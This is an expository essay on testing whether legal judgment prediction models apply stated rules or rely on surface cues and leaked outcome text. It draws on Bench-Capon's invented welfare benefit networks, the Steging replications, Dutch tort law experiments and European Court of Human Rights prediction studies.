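# Testing whether models apply stated rules or predict outcomes from surface features of cases

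## Why a correct verdict does not show that a rule was applied

Legal judgment prediction is the machine-learning task of naming a court's decision from text or data about the case. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, point to strong results from systems for the European Court of Human Rights, the Supreme People's Court of China and the Supreme Court of India. Users can now also give a large language model a statute and a set of facts and ask for the verdict directly. Both approaches are usually scored by how many verdicts are correct, which doesn't show how the system reached them. It may have checked the conditions of a rule against the facts, or it may have relied on features that merely correlate with one outcome. To find out which, researchers deliberately change something, such as the facts, the wording or the law itself,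 and record whether the verdict changes.

Suppose a town has one rule about rental deposits. A tenant gets the deposit back if the tenant gave notice in writing, gave it at least 30 days before leaving, and owes no rent. Otherwise, the landlord keeps it. Dana emailed the landlord on 1 March, moved out on 15 April owing nothing, and kept a copy of the email. Who gets the deposit?

One program, a rule checker, goes through the conditions and finds for Dana because an email is writing, 45 days is more than 30, and Dana owes no rent. Another program, a phrase matcher, has learned from old case files in which the words "kept a copy" appear mostly where the tenant won. It finds those words in Dana's file and also finds for Dana. Both verdicts are right, so they don't show which program applied the rule. Changing the email's date to 5 April leaves only ten days' notice, and the rule checker then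 finds for the landlord while the phrase matcher still finds for Dana. Restoring the date and deleting the remark about the copy changes only the phrase matcher's verdict.

The words "kept a copy" are a surface cue, a feature that correlates with the outcome in the data but is not a reason for it under the rule. The cue might work because a local tenants' union advises some tenants to keep copies and to send notice early. The advice would then be a confounder, a factor linked to both the input and the outcome that makes an irrelevant feature look predictive. If the union closes, the cue may stop working even though the law has not changed.

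### Shortcuts and leaks

Shortcut learning means doing well on a test by relying on surface cues instead of what the test's designers wanted to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from across machine learning and adds a toy experiment, in which the researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the researchers changed the positions, so it had learned position.

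Geirhos and colleagues concluded that as long as the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, nobody can tell from the score which of the three rules the network uses. This applies directly to law. Machine-learning researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test parts, which leaves every cue in both. Only examples that differ systematically from the training data can show which rule the network uses. In one medical case from the same article, a program that detected pneumonia from X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

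Court data have their own shortcut, leakage, which is information in the input that reveals the outcome and would not have been available before the decision. Most researchers work with published judgments, which judges write after deciding the case. Watson and colleagues give the example of a text in which a party "failed to establish" an allegation. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) similarly objects that the inputs in many forecasting studies do not reflect what a litigant knew when it mattered. A forecaster may fairly use Dana's "kept a copy", which anyone could have known before the hearing, but "failed to establish" reveals the outcome.

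The usual scores do not catch either problem. Accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right, and it can be misleadingly high when one outcome is common. In the 33,158 claims that Watson and colleagues took from the UK Employment Tribunal, claimants lost 48.8% and won 39.5%, and the remaining 11.7% ended in some other way. A program that always answers "loss" would be right on almost half of them. F1 is calculated separately for each outcome. For losses, it combines precision P, the share of the model's "loss" answers that were correct, with recall R, the share of real losses that the model found, using the formula F1 = 2PR / (P + R). For the program that always answers "loss", P is 0.488 and R is 1, so F1 for losses is about 0.66, while F1 for each of the other outcomes is zero. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the outcomes, here about 0.22, so rare outcomes count as much as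 common ones. A low macro-F1 can therefore expose a program that always guesses the most common outcome, but macro-F1 does not expose a model that relies on a good cue, because the cue raises macro-F1 just as it raises accuracy.

### Forecasting a court and applying its rule

Work on legal prediction often conflates forecasting what a court will do with working out what the rule requires. Suppose Dana gave 28 days' notice, which is too short under the rule, so the landlord keeps the deposit. But Judge Marsh always forgives a day or two. If Marsh hears the case, the correct forecast is that Dana wins, even though the correct application of the rule is that Dana loses. The two answers differ whenever a court departs from the rule. The judge's name is then strong evidence for a forecast (forecasters do use the identities of judges and lawyers), but Dana's lawyer could not offer it as a legal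 reason for Dana to win. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the task, since ignoring the judge's name would make a forecast worse.

Oliver Wendell Holmes defended the forecasting view in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He told lawyers that their object of study was prediction, and he defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, even judging a fact legally irrelevant is a forecast. A lawyer does not mention that the client wore a white hat when making the contract, because the lawyer foresees that the court will act the same way whatever the client wore. Read literally, Holmes's definition would seem to make Marsh's leniency part of the town's law.

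The standard reply comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and *On Hart's Ways* (Finnis, 2007) sets out his argument. A judge who punishes an offender "takes the rule as his guide" and treats the breach as the justification for the punishment. When the judge calls a rule valid, he is giving part of the reason for his decision, not predicting it. Hart illustrated the difference with a red traffic light. An onlooker can take the light as a sign that cars will stop, but drivers who accept the rule take it as a signal to stop.

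Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, discuss an algorithm that correctly predicted 70% of US Supreme Court decisions from data such as the date and the lower court the case came from. It cannot explain a prediction in legal terms, because none of those features bears on the merits. They conclude that only legal justifications should matter to a judge. They also show that the algorithm's reasons matter to forecasters. Anyone who expects a test score to hold for future cases must assume that judges will keep deciding on the same grounds, that the mix of cases will stay the same, and that the algorithm was right for the right reasons.

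How far forecasting verdicts overlaps with checking rules depends on how judges decide, and theories of that differ. *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism* (Leiter, 2010) defines legal formalism as the view that the legal reasons open to a judge justify exactly one outcome, either in all cases or in some significant and contested range of them. Formalism also holds that the judge can reach that outcome without drawing on morality or political philosophy. Leiter distinguishes this from "Vulgar Formalism", the view that judging is mechanical deduction, which hardly anyone now defends. If formalism is true and judges do their work well, a perfect forecaster and a perfect rule checker will agree.

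The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s denied the first of those claims. They thought that legal reasons leave more than one outcome open, at least in most of the cases that people litigate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy*, most of them explained judges' decisions by nonlegal reasons, such as a sense of fairness or the norms of a trade. They wanted scholars to describe and predict decisions instead of prescribing a single correct one.

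Testing a model doesn't require settling this dispute, but the dispute does limit which cases are useful. Where the law leaves the outcome open, no one can mark an answer wrong for failing to follow the rule. A test of rule application therefore needs cases in which the rule gives one answer, whatever a court might do. A 30-day limit suits such a test much better than a requirement of "reasonable notice" does.

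### Measuring invariance and sensitivity

Let f(x, r) be the model's answer to facts x under rule r, and let y be the correct answer under that rule. An edit turns the pair (x, r) into a new pair (x′, r′), whose correct answer is y′. It may touch the facts, the rule or both. An irrelevant edit leaves the correct answer alone, so y′ = y. A material edit alters it, so y′ ≠ y. Two measures follow:

- Invariance is the share of irrelevant edits after which f(x′, r′) = f(x, r).
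- Sensitivity is the share of material edits after which f(x′, r′) ≠ f(x, r) and f(x′, r′) = y′. The answer has to change, and it has to change to the right one.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, use nearly the same scheme for criminal law. Their irrelevant edits include the defendant's gender or wealth, a paraphrase of the facts, and a reference to a similar statute that does not apply. Their material edits include a switch from intent to negligence, a different sum of money, and facts that amount to self-defence. But their formula for the second measure is looser, because it counts any change of answer. If an edit turns a theft into a fraud and the model changes its answer from theft to robbery, that counts as a success under their formula but not under the definition above.

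*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) defines invariance as the requirement that a model's output not depend on features with no causal relevance to the request. This requirement alone is far too easy to satisfy, because a model that never changes its answer satisfies it perfectly. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its own method would give a perfect score to a model that produced the same generic text every time. Sensitivity alone is also too easy to satisfy, because a model that changes its answer after any small change to the input will also change it when it should.

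Suppose that, under the rule, the tenant should win 50 of 100 deposit disputes from Dana's town and the landlord should win the other 50. The words "kept a copy" appear in 40 of the files where the tenant should win and in 10 of the files where the landlord should. The phrase matcher answers "tenant" when it finds the words and "landlord" when it doesn't, so it gets 40 cases right in each group. Its accuracy is 80%. Its macro-F1, a more careful score, is also 0.80, so neither score shows that the matcher isn't applying the rule.

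The irrelevant edit changes the tenant's name and the street in all 100 files. The words the phrase matcher looks for stay the same, so none of its answers change and its invariance is 100%. The material edit keeps the facts but reverses the rule, so that a tenant who meets all the conditions loses the deposit and any other tenant gets it back. The correct answer flips in every case. The phrase matcher doesn't use the rule, so f(x, r′) = f(x, r) throughout and its sensitivity is zero. Its accuracy drops to 20%, because it is now right only in the 20 cases it got wrong before.

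| Program | Accuracy, original rule | Invariance | Sensitivity, rule reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Phrase matcher | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Always answers "tenant" | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Phrase matcher that flips its answer after any edit | 80% | 0% | 80% |

The phrase matcher's perfect invariance depends largely on the choice of edits. If the experimenter had deleted "kept a copy" from the 50 files that contain it, all 50 answers would have flipped, and invariance on those edits would have been zero. An invariance score covers only the cues the experimenter varied. The method is also limited in practice because many judgment predictors take no rule as input, so an experimenter can edit the facts but not the law.

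Unlike the phrase matcher, real language models sometimes change their answers when only the wording of a question changes. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) tested two seven-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy fell by 0.06 to 0.10 when the questions were paraphrased. The drop understates how many answers changed, because some went from wrong to right and partly offset the losses. A larger model may well be less sensitive to wording. But a verdict that changes after a material edit might have changed after any edit of that size, and an experimenter has to rule this out for the model being tested.

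The effect of a material edit should be compared with a baseline, which is how often the verdict changes after an edit that leaves the material facts alone. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes one way to build this baseline. The tester measures what fraction of the text the targeted edit changed, then has a language model paraphrase the original, changing about the same fraction but keeping the meaning. A cruder version puts a fixed, off-topic sentence before the original text. If a model changes its verdict after 30 of 100 material edits and 25 of 100 paraphrases of equal size, only about five points can be attributed to the legal change. If it changed its verdict after only 2 of the paraphrases, the gap would be 28 points, which is much stronger evidence that the model responds to the legal change.

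*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) runs this kind of check on human-rights cases. Across six models, swapping the legal authority changed the verdict in 31% to 59% of cases. For most of the models, rewording alone accounted for well under half of those changes. Sensitivity to wording therefore probably doesn't explain all of them, although with 30 cases per model, a single verdict shifts a model's rate by about three percentage points.

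## Neural networks trained on cases made from a known rule

Real court decisions are poorly suited to testing whether a model has learned a rule, because nobody can be certain which rule produced them. A researcher can instead write the rule first, generate cases at random and label each one by applying the rule. A judge's leniency then cannot affect the labels, and no case text is written after the decision. When a model trained on these cases makes mistakes, the researcher can work out which condition of the rule it missed.

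Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a problem for this reason. Neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights, looked attractive for law because they seemed to need only a stock of decided cases and no expert to write out the rules. But if nobody fully understands an area of law, nobody can judge whether a network has found acceptable grounds for its answers. So Bench-Capon made up a welfare benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A person qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

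1. The person is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The person paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The person is the patient's spouse.
4. The person is not absent from the UK.
5. The person's capital does not exceed £3,000.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

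The conditions depend on twelve features, counting each of the five contribution years separately. Bench-Capon added 52 noise features, random values with no bearing on the outcome, to see whether they would interfere with the networks' learning. The age-gender and patient-distance conditions are the hardest to learn because the effect of one feature depends on another. Gender matters only between ages 60 and 65, and a long journey counts for or against the claim depending on the type of patient.

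### How four conditions can pass for six

Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between input and output). The training data described 2,400 generated people, half of them eligible. The ineligible half consisted of six equal groups. Everyone in a group failed one particular condition, and the program filled in everything else at random. On 2,000 new people from the same generator, the networks got 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% right.

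To test how the networks used age, Bench-Capon varied it from 0 to 100 in cases that met the other five conditions, for men and women separately. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at the pensionable age. In the networks with one and two hidden layers, it stayed close to 1 at every age, so they accepted even small children. The three-layer network did respond to age and gender, but it accepted people who were far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women differed by 15 years instead of five. None of the three networks responded to distance and patient type.

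The networks could score well while missing two conditions because ineligible people usually failed several at once. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2022) repeated the experiment with modern software and reports that they failed 4.1 of the six on average. It calls this kind of data type A. Bench-Capon calculated the effect for 1,200 ineligible people, with 200 built to fail each condition and a 50% chance of also failing each of the others. A program that checks only whether the person is the patient's spouse catches 700 of them: the 200 built to fail that condition and half of the other 1,000. Checking two conditions catches 1,000 people, three catches 1,125, and four catches 1,175. The four-condition program also accepts all 1,200 eligible people, so it is right in 98.95% of cases without checking the other two conditions.

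The remedy was to change the ineligible people in the training data so that each fails exactly one condition and meets the other five, which prevents any condition from standing in for another. Steging and colleagues call this type B data. Bench-Capon's original networks scored only 72% to 77% on such people. After retraining on type B data, the networks with one and two hidden layers scored about 98% on them and still scored 99% on type A. The three-layer network never got much above 80% in training. Retraining also brought what the networks learned closer to the actual rule, though not completely. The retrained network learned the five-year gap between men and women, but its pensionable ages were 45 and 50, and its change in the distance condition came at about 40 miles.

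Bench-Capon saw a case for expecting real claims to look more like type B than type A, since people tend to claim a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, and those who fail would then fail narrowly. But that assumes claimants understand the conditions. A developer who doesn't know the rule can't tell which type a set of past cases resembles, and the test score won't help, as with the stars and moons.

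### The replication

Steging and colleagues rebuilt the three networks with the same layer sizes and repeated every run 50 times. They added two test sets that each isolate one condition. In the age-gender set, all 40,000 people meet the other five conditions, and every combination of gender and age (in steps of five years) appears equally often. The patient-distance set varies the type of patient and the distance in the same way. A network can do well on either set only if it has learned the condition that set isolates.

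The table gives their results for the networks with one hidden layer. For comparison, the first row gives the calculated scores of a program that checks conditions 2 to 5 perfectly and ignores age, gender, patient type and distance. Its type A score is higher than Bench-Capon's 98.95% because people fail some conditions more than half the time. For instance, 81% of people fail the contributions condition when values are random.

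| Program or training data | Type A test | Type B test | Age-gender set | Patient-distance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks four conditions | 99.8% | 83.3% | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| Network, 2,400 type A cases | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| Network, 2,400 type B cases | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Network, 50,000 type A cases | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| Network, 50,000 type B cases | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

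With the original amount of type A data, the modern networks closely repeated the 1993 result. Their score on the patient-distance set is almost exactly what a program would get by answering "eligible" every time, so the distance condition had practically no influence on their answers. Age had a little influence, since they scored above the 42.5% that the same strategy would get on the age-gender set. A network that missed only these two conditions would score 83.3% on type B data, but these networks scored about 72%, so they must have learned some of the other four conditions badly. Steging and colleagues built no sets to isolate those four, so it is unknown which ones the networks missed.

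Training on about twenty times as many type A cases helped less than one might expect. The networks scored 99.8% on type A and 81% to 83% on type B, where the four-condition program scores about the same. They became somewhat sensitive to the two difficult conditions, but scored only 60% to 67% on the sets that isolate those conditions. A developer who saw only the type A score would have no reason to look for this weakness.

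Changing the type of training cases improved scores much more. Networks trained on 2,400 type B cases scored better on both isolating sets than networks trained on 50,000 type A cases. With 50,000 type B cases, all three networks scored between 95% and 99% on those sets, and their output changed at age 60 for women and 65 for men, as the rule requires. The networks could therefore learn the conditions despite the 52 noise features, but type A data did too little to make them do so. Steging and colleagues also tried a simplified benefit with only the age-gender and patient-distance conditions and no noise features. The networks then scored around 98% or more on every test, whichever type of data they trained on.

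The table also shows why choosing a model by its test score can go wrong. Among the networks trained on 2,400 cases, the type A network scores 99.0% on the type A test and the type B network scores 96.1%. A developer who had only that test would pick the type A network, whose predictions don't depend on how far away the hospital is.

Other kinds of learning program have had similar trouble with this benefit. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, by Steging, Renooij and colleagues, lists several later projects that reused the data. In one, a program called HeRo, which produces readable rules, reached high accuracy with rules that omitted the contributions condition. In another, an expert explained to the program why particular cases had come out wrong. After six explanations, its rules were very accurate, with a slight error in the distance threshold. That is encouraging, but the expert had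 to know the rule already.

### Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues then moved from an invented benefit to a real statute, articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code, which set out when a person must repair damage done to someone else. In their version, the person's act must have caused damage. The act must also be unlawful, meaning that it violated a right, a statutory duty or an unwritten rule of proper social conduct, though a ground of justification can excuse the first two kinds of violation. It must be imputable to the person, either because the person was at fault or because the law or common opinion makes them answerable for the cause. If the act violated a statutory duty, that duty must have been meant to prevent this kind of damage.

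Ten yes-or-no features describe each case, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, and 112 of them carry a duty to repair. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, many of them repeats, scored at or near 100% on every test. This shows very little, since a table of all 1,024 answers would score as well. The more realistic test used 500 training cases, which covered about 35% of the possible ones. These networks still scored 98% to 99% on test sets in which half the cases carried a duty to repair.

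In the isolating set for imputability, all 128 cases meet the other conditions and 112 are imputable, so a network that ignored imputability would still get 87.5% right. The networks scored 91.2%, 94.4% and 91.5%, only a little better. (The published formulas swap the names "unlawfulness" and "imputability", but the make-up of the two test sets fits the statute.)

Two of the published tables imply different error rates on the 16 non-imputable cases. One gives the three-layer network's average output on those cases as 0.875, where it should be 0. Steging and colleagues read this as a wrong answer in 87.5% of them and conclude that the networks "largely ignored" imputability. But 14 errors in 128 cases would mean an accuracy of 89%, and their accuracy table gives that network 91.5%. That is about 11 errors, so the network got at most about 68% of the 16 cases wrong. The same calculation gives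 a maximum of 45% for the network with two hidden layers. The average output for unlawfulness doesn't fit its accuracy either, so the accuracy table, which also reports the spread over 50 runs, seems safer to use. On its figures, two of the three networks probably got most of the non-imputable cases wrong, and the other got nearly half wrong.

A likely explanation is that imputability alone rarely decides a case. Of the 912 cases with no duty to repair, only those 16 fail on imputability alone, so a training set of 500, half of it without a duty, would contain about four of them on average. A program that applied every condition except imputability would score about 99% on the ordinary test, so learning that condition could raise the score by only about one percentage point. Type A data has the same weakness, but here it comes from the structure of a real statute. When a law has many conditions,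 cases that depend on exactly one of them will be rare unless someone deliberately includes them.

### Testing one condition at a time

From these experiments Steging and colleagues draw a general method, which they compare to unit testing, the programmer's habit of checking each part of a program separately. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's ordinary accuracy, and continue only if it is high enough for the model to be worth examining.
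2. Use expert knowledge of the law to design test sets that each target one element of the rule.
3. Run the model on those sets and compare its outputs with the ones the rule requires.

The method works for any kind of model because it needs no access to the model's internals. It also measures sensitivity and invariance together. In the age-gender set, changing a woman's age from 55 to 60 is a material edit, while changing it from 30 to 55 is an irrelevant one.

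Another way to look for the rule, without test sets, is to examine the network itself. Bench-Capon trained a network in reverse, with the outcome as input and the features as output, and ranked the features by how strongly they responded. The spouse and absence features stood out very clearly. But two noise features ranked above gender, and distance and patient type didn't stand out at all, since an eligible person can have either type of patient and almost any distance. *Rationale discovery and explainable AI* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) used SHAP and LIME, two newer techniques that estimate how much each feature contributed to an output. Such estimates are useful, but a network can use a feature wrongly, as the three-layer network did when it put 15 years between men and women.

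In a follow-up, *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij added a fourth step, retraining the network on cases designed around the weaknesses found with the test sets. They generated cases from a model that legal experts had built of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Each case has 32 yes-or-no facts that settle five issues, and there is a violation only if all five are true. They scored the networks on a correlation scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A network trained on 5,000 ordinary cases scored 99.5 overall, but 93.1 and 94.9 on the sets that isolate the two most complex issues. A network trained on 5,000 cases in which every non-violation failed on a single issue scored 98.3 and 99.1 on those two sets, and 99.9 overall.

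They also deliberately degraded the training data, since real legal data often contain errors and gaps and may include only a few hundred usable cases. The tailored cases still gave better results when up to about 30% of the facts were wrong, and their advantage was largest when there were few training cases. But the researchers used the full rule to tailor the cases before they degraded the data.

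The main limit of this approach is that designing an isolating set requires knowing the condition to isolate and being sure that every other condition holds. Bench-Capon could tell that the networks had missed two conditions only because he had written all six. Yet anyone who knows the full rule can program it directly, and Steging and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' model of Article 6 would outperform the networks trained on its cases. These experiments are therefore more useful for showing that a network can score highly without learning the full rule than for building legal software. Partial knowledge may still be enough for a partial test, since a lawyer who is certain of a single time limit can take cases that clearly qualify and change only the dates.

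The cases are also much tidier than real ones. Each fact is given as a number or a yes or no, so the networks never have to read a judgment or decide whether an email counts as notice in writing. No precedent changes the rule partway through. Bench-Capon repeated the experiment with the sharp thresholds blurred and got broadly the same results, but this covers only one kind of legal vagueness. The networks are also tiny, and the one with a single hidden layer has about 800 parameters on the welfare data.

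Nobody told these networks the rule. They had to infer it from examples, and a four-condition rule fitted the type A examples almost as well as the real one. Their errors show a failure to discover a rule, which is different from failing to follow a known one. A person who learned the rule for the benefit from the same 2,400 files might well have missed the distance condition too. A language model with the six conditions in its prompt doesn't have to infer them, so its mistakes need separate tests. Steging and colleagues later tested language models, in 2025. The design of the test cases for the small networks also applies to language models. To find out whether a condition affects the answer, the tester needs cases in which nothing else can decide it.

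## The European Court of Human Rights and facts written after the decision

The facts in a published judgment come from the judges who decided the case, unlike those in the invented welfare cases. Some of the best-known attempts to predict court decisions from text use the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which appear online in a standard layout.

The Court hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Nearly all come from individuals, who must first have gone through their own country's courts. Most applications fail at the first stage, admissibility, often on procedural grounds such as a missed deadline. In 2015, the Court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits. It sends roughly 15% to 20% of applications to the government concerned, with a summary of the facts as the applicant describes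 them and a list of questions. The Court publishes these summaries, called communicated cases, often years before it decides.

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, describe the main parts of a judgment:

- Procedure: how the case moved through the Court, from application to judgment.
- Facts: the circumstances of the case, meaning the events and the national proceedings, followed by the relevant national law and other treaties.
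- Law: the parties' legal arguments and the Court's own reasons.
- Operative provisions: the decision itself.

The Court writes the circumstances itself, and the final version appears with the judgment, after the government has given its side. In one sense this text is the right input for a rule checker, because courts apply the law to the facts they have found. But the Court writes it after the decision, and may have chosen and worded the facts to fit the outcome. Suppose many tenants in Dana's town also complain about damp. A judge who finds for the tenant might mention the damp, while a judge who rejects the claim because the notice came too late has no reason to. A program could then learn to associate "damp" with winning, even though no sentence in the facts reveals the verdict.

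### The 79% result

Aletras and colleagues collected 584 cases under three articles of the Convention: 250 on torture and inhuman treatment (Article 3), 80 on fair trial (Article 6) and 254 on private and family life (Article 8). Half the cases under each article ended in a violation, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. They took the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words from each part of the judgments except the operative provisions. They also grouped sequences that tended to occur in the same cases into 30 "topics".

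They then trained a support vector machine, which gives each feature a weight and predicts a violation if the weighted sum is above a threshold. A word sequence with a positive weight counts towards a violation wherever it occurs. Such a sum could not represent Bench-Capon's distance condition, where a long journey counts for out-patients and against in-patients, unless a single phrase happened to include both the distance and the type of patient.

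Combining the circumstances and the topics gave the best average accuracy, 79%. The circumstances alone gave 76%, and the law section alone 62%. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for the legal realists, because the facts predicted the outcome better than the legal reasons did. They added that a sophisticated formalist could also explain the result.

Accurate predictions from the facts section of a judgment don't show that judges respond to something other than law. Even a simple formalist, who thinks judges decide cases by applying rules to facts, would expect such accuracy. If a town's judges apply the same rule perfectly in every tenant's case, only the facts can explain why some tenants win and others lose, so a program given only the facts would predict the outcomes very well.

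The low score of the law section is also weak evidence, because 360 of the 584 cases had no such section in the data. Aletras and colleagues attribute the missing sections to inadmissible cases, which they counted as non-violations. But the dataset contains only 292 non-violations, so at least 68 of the cases without a law section must have been violations. Those sections must be missing for another reason, perhaps the automatic text extraction.

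### Objections to calling it prediction

Aletras and colleagues wanted to know whether a program could predict outcomes from applications and lawyers' briefs, but they had no access to those documents, so they used published judgments as a stand-in. They argued that the circumstances section could be trusted because the Court usually relies on facts that national courts have already established, it must present them neutrally, and the parties rarely dispute them. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the section's wording might still be tailored to the outcome.

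Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, found these reasons unconvincing. They argue that almost any judge writing an opinion knows which version of the facts best supports it, and can highlight favourable facts and omit unfavourable ones. They compare the study to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal for breakfast from a report of what was on the judge's plate at the time. A real prediction would need the parties' filings or other data from before the judgment.

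They also object to the choice of cases. The Court doesn't report most inadmissible applications, so the data leave out many disputes that a procedural rule settled, however compelling the facts were. This biases any comparison between the influence of facts and of law. Aletras and colleagues themselves made the related point that disputes that reach an international court may be those in which the law was already unclear.

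Newspapers had called the program an "AI judge", and Bench-Capon's *Legal Cases* mainly addresses that idea. He argues that a judge's ruling is meant to guide future cases, whereas machine learning classifies past ones, and that in law the explanation matters more than the verdict. He adds that wrongly deciding 20% of cases would be unacceptable. These are good reasons not to let the program decide cases, but a forecaster who is right 80% of the time could still be useful. He also objects, based on his own welfare networks, that a high score does not show that a program has found the grounds on which the Court decides. This objection applies to forecasters too.

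In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues identify a more direct form of leakage, which is that the inputs still included arguments from the law section, and these can reveal the verdict. In *Palau-Martinez v. France*, for instance, that section contains the words "The Court has found a violation of Articles 8 and 14". According to Pasquale and Cashwell, the topics came from entire opinions, which is probably how such text reached the best model. This leakage can't account for most of the result, though, since the circumstances alone gave 76% accuracy.

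### Removing the law section and predicting later years

In 2020, researchers at the University of Groningen published a larger experiment that left out the law section, the decision, any separate opinions and the judges' names. They trained a separate support vector machine for each of nine articles of the Convention, and average accuracy was 75%. On the three articles that Aletras and colleagues had studied, it was 77%, with 1,942 cases instead of 584. The Groningen researchers also ran an experiment that used only the judges' surnames.

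The weights of these models show which phrases most influenced their predictions. For Article 2, the right to life, "Chechen Republic" was among the phrases that counted most towards a violation, while "Bosnia and Herzegovina" counted against one. The Court heard many complaints that Russian forces had killed people in Chechnya and that the authorities had not investigated properly. A mention of Chechnya therefore helps predict a violation, but it is not a legal reason for finding one. Other influential phrases, such as "in case no", had no apparent meaning.

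The Groningen group also tested the models on later cases. They trained on judgments up to 2013 and tested on those from 2014–2015 and 2016–2017, for Articles 3, 6 and 8. In another run, they trained on judgments up to 2005 and tested on those from 2016–2017. Average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%, and the models did worse as the gap in time grew.

Less training data does not explain the drop in accuracy for the models trained on cases up to 2013. When the researchers drew equally small training sets from all years mixed together, accuracy stayed close to 77%. The model trained on cases up to 2005 had much less data (112 cases for Article 3 instead of 356), which probably explains part of its drop.

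Mixing the years puts the same temporary cues into the training and test data, as with the stars and moons. A phrase linked to one conflict or one government's practices may stop predicting outcomes when the Court hears other disputes. But the Court's interpretation of the Convention also changes, which would lower the accuracy even of a program that had correctly learned the old one. The fall in accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

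All these models still used facts from final judgments. The Groningen group defended this by arguing that the Court lists the facts when it communicates an application to the government, several years before the judgment, and that they do not change afterward. If so, a model should do about as well on the earlier summaries.

### The same cases before and after the decision

Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, several of them from the same group, tested this in 2021. They linked communicated cases to their outcomes and trained two versions of each model on the same cases. One version used the facts from the final judgment, and the other used the communicated case, including the Court's questions to the government. The models predicted whether the Court would find a violation of any article. The researchers always trained them on earlier years and tested them on the next one, so changes over time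 could affect both versions.

The table gives macro-F1 for two of the three models. Hierarchical BERT is a neural network built on a language model already trained on large amounts of text. It processes each numbered fact separately and then combines the results.

| Year of decision | Support vector machine, final facts | Support vector machine, earlier summary | Hierarchical BERT, final facts | Hierarchical BERT, earlier summary |
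|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The most widely quoted result is the fall from 0.92 to 0.64 for Hierarchical BERT in 2019, the year with by far the largest gap. The gap was still large in the three years before, between 0.16 and 0.18.

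In 2020, the gap disappeared because the scores on final facts fell sharply. Hierarchical BERT correctly identified 92% of the non-violations that year but only 38% of the violations. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length and vocabulary of the texts, the mix of states and the Court's policies, and found no explanation. The drop looks like the result of a cue that stopped working, but nobody has identified such a cue, and an undetected problem in the data could have had the same effect.

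Models do worse on the earlier summaries than on the final facts for at least two reasons. First, the summaries can't leak the outcome, since nobody knew it when the Court wrote them. Second, they lack relevant information. They give only the applicant's account, which may be incomplete or wrong, while the final facts also draw on the government's reply. Suppose Dana says that the email was sent on 1 March, but the landlord proves that it was sent on 5 April. Even with no leakage, a perfect rule checker would get the case right from the judge's findings but not from Dana's account.

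Medvedeva and colleagues attribute the gap to the ruling's effect on how the facts are worded. The final facts were only slightly longer than the summary, at about 2,000 words against 1,800. When the researchers cut words from the middle of the final facts to match the summary's length, the support vector machine scored 0.83 for 2019 and 0.77 for 2018, about as well as before. This rules out length as the cause, but the final facts could still contain better information, because a judge's finding that an email arrived late may take no more words than the tenant's claim that it arrived on time.

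A stronger reason to suspect leakage is that Hierarchical BERT used only the first eight facts of each case, and at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each fact. Medvedeva and colleagues note that the opening facts generally concern the applicant and the procedure, while the events behind the complaint tend to come later. A model that scores 0.92 mainly from such material is unlikely to be checking the conditions for a violation.

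The type of document may also have revealed the outcome. Medvedeva and colleagues' non-violation cases included applications that the Court had found inadmissible on their merits, which end in an admissibility decision instead of a full judgment. If the two kinds of document present the facts differently, a model could score well by telling them apart. The earlier summaries would lack this cue because they all come from the same stage of the process.

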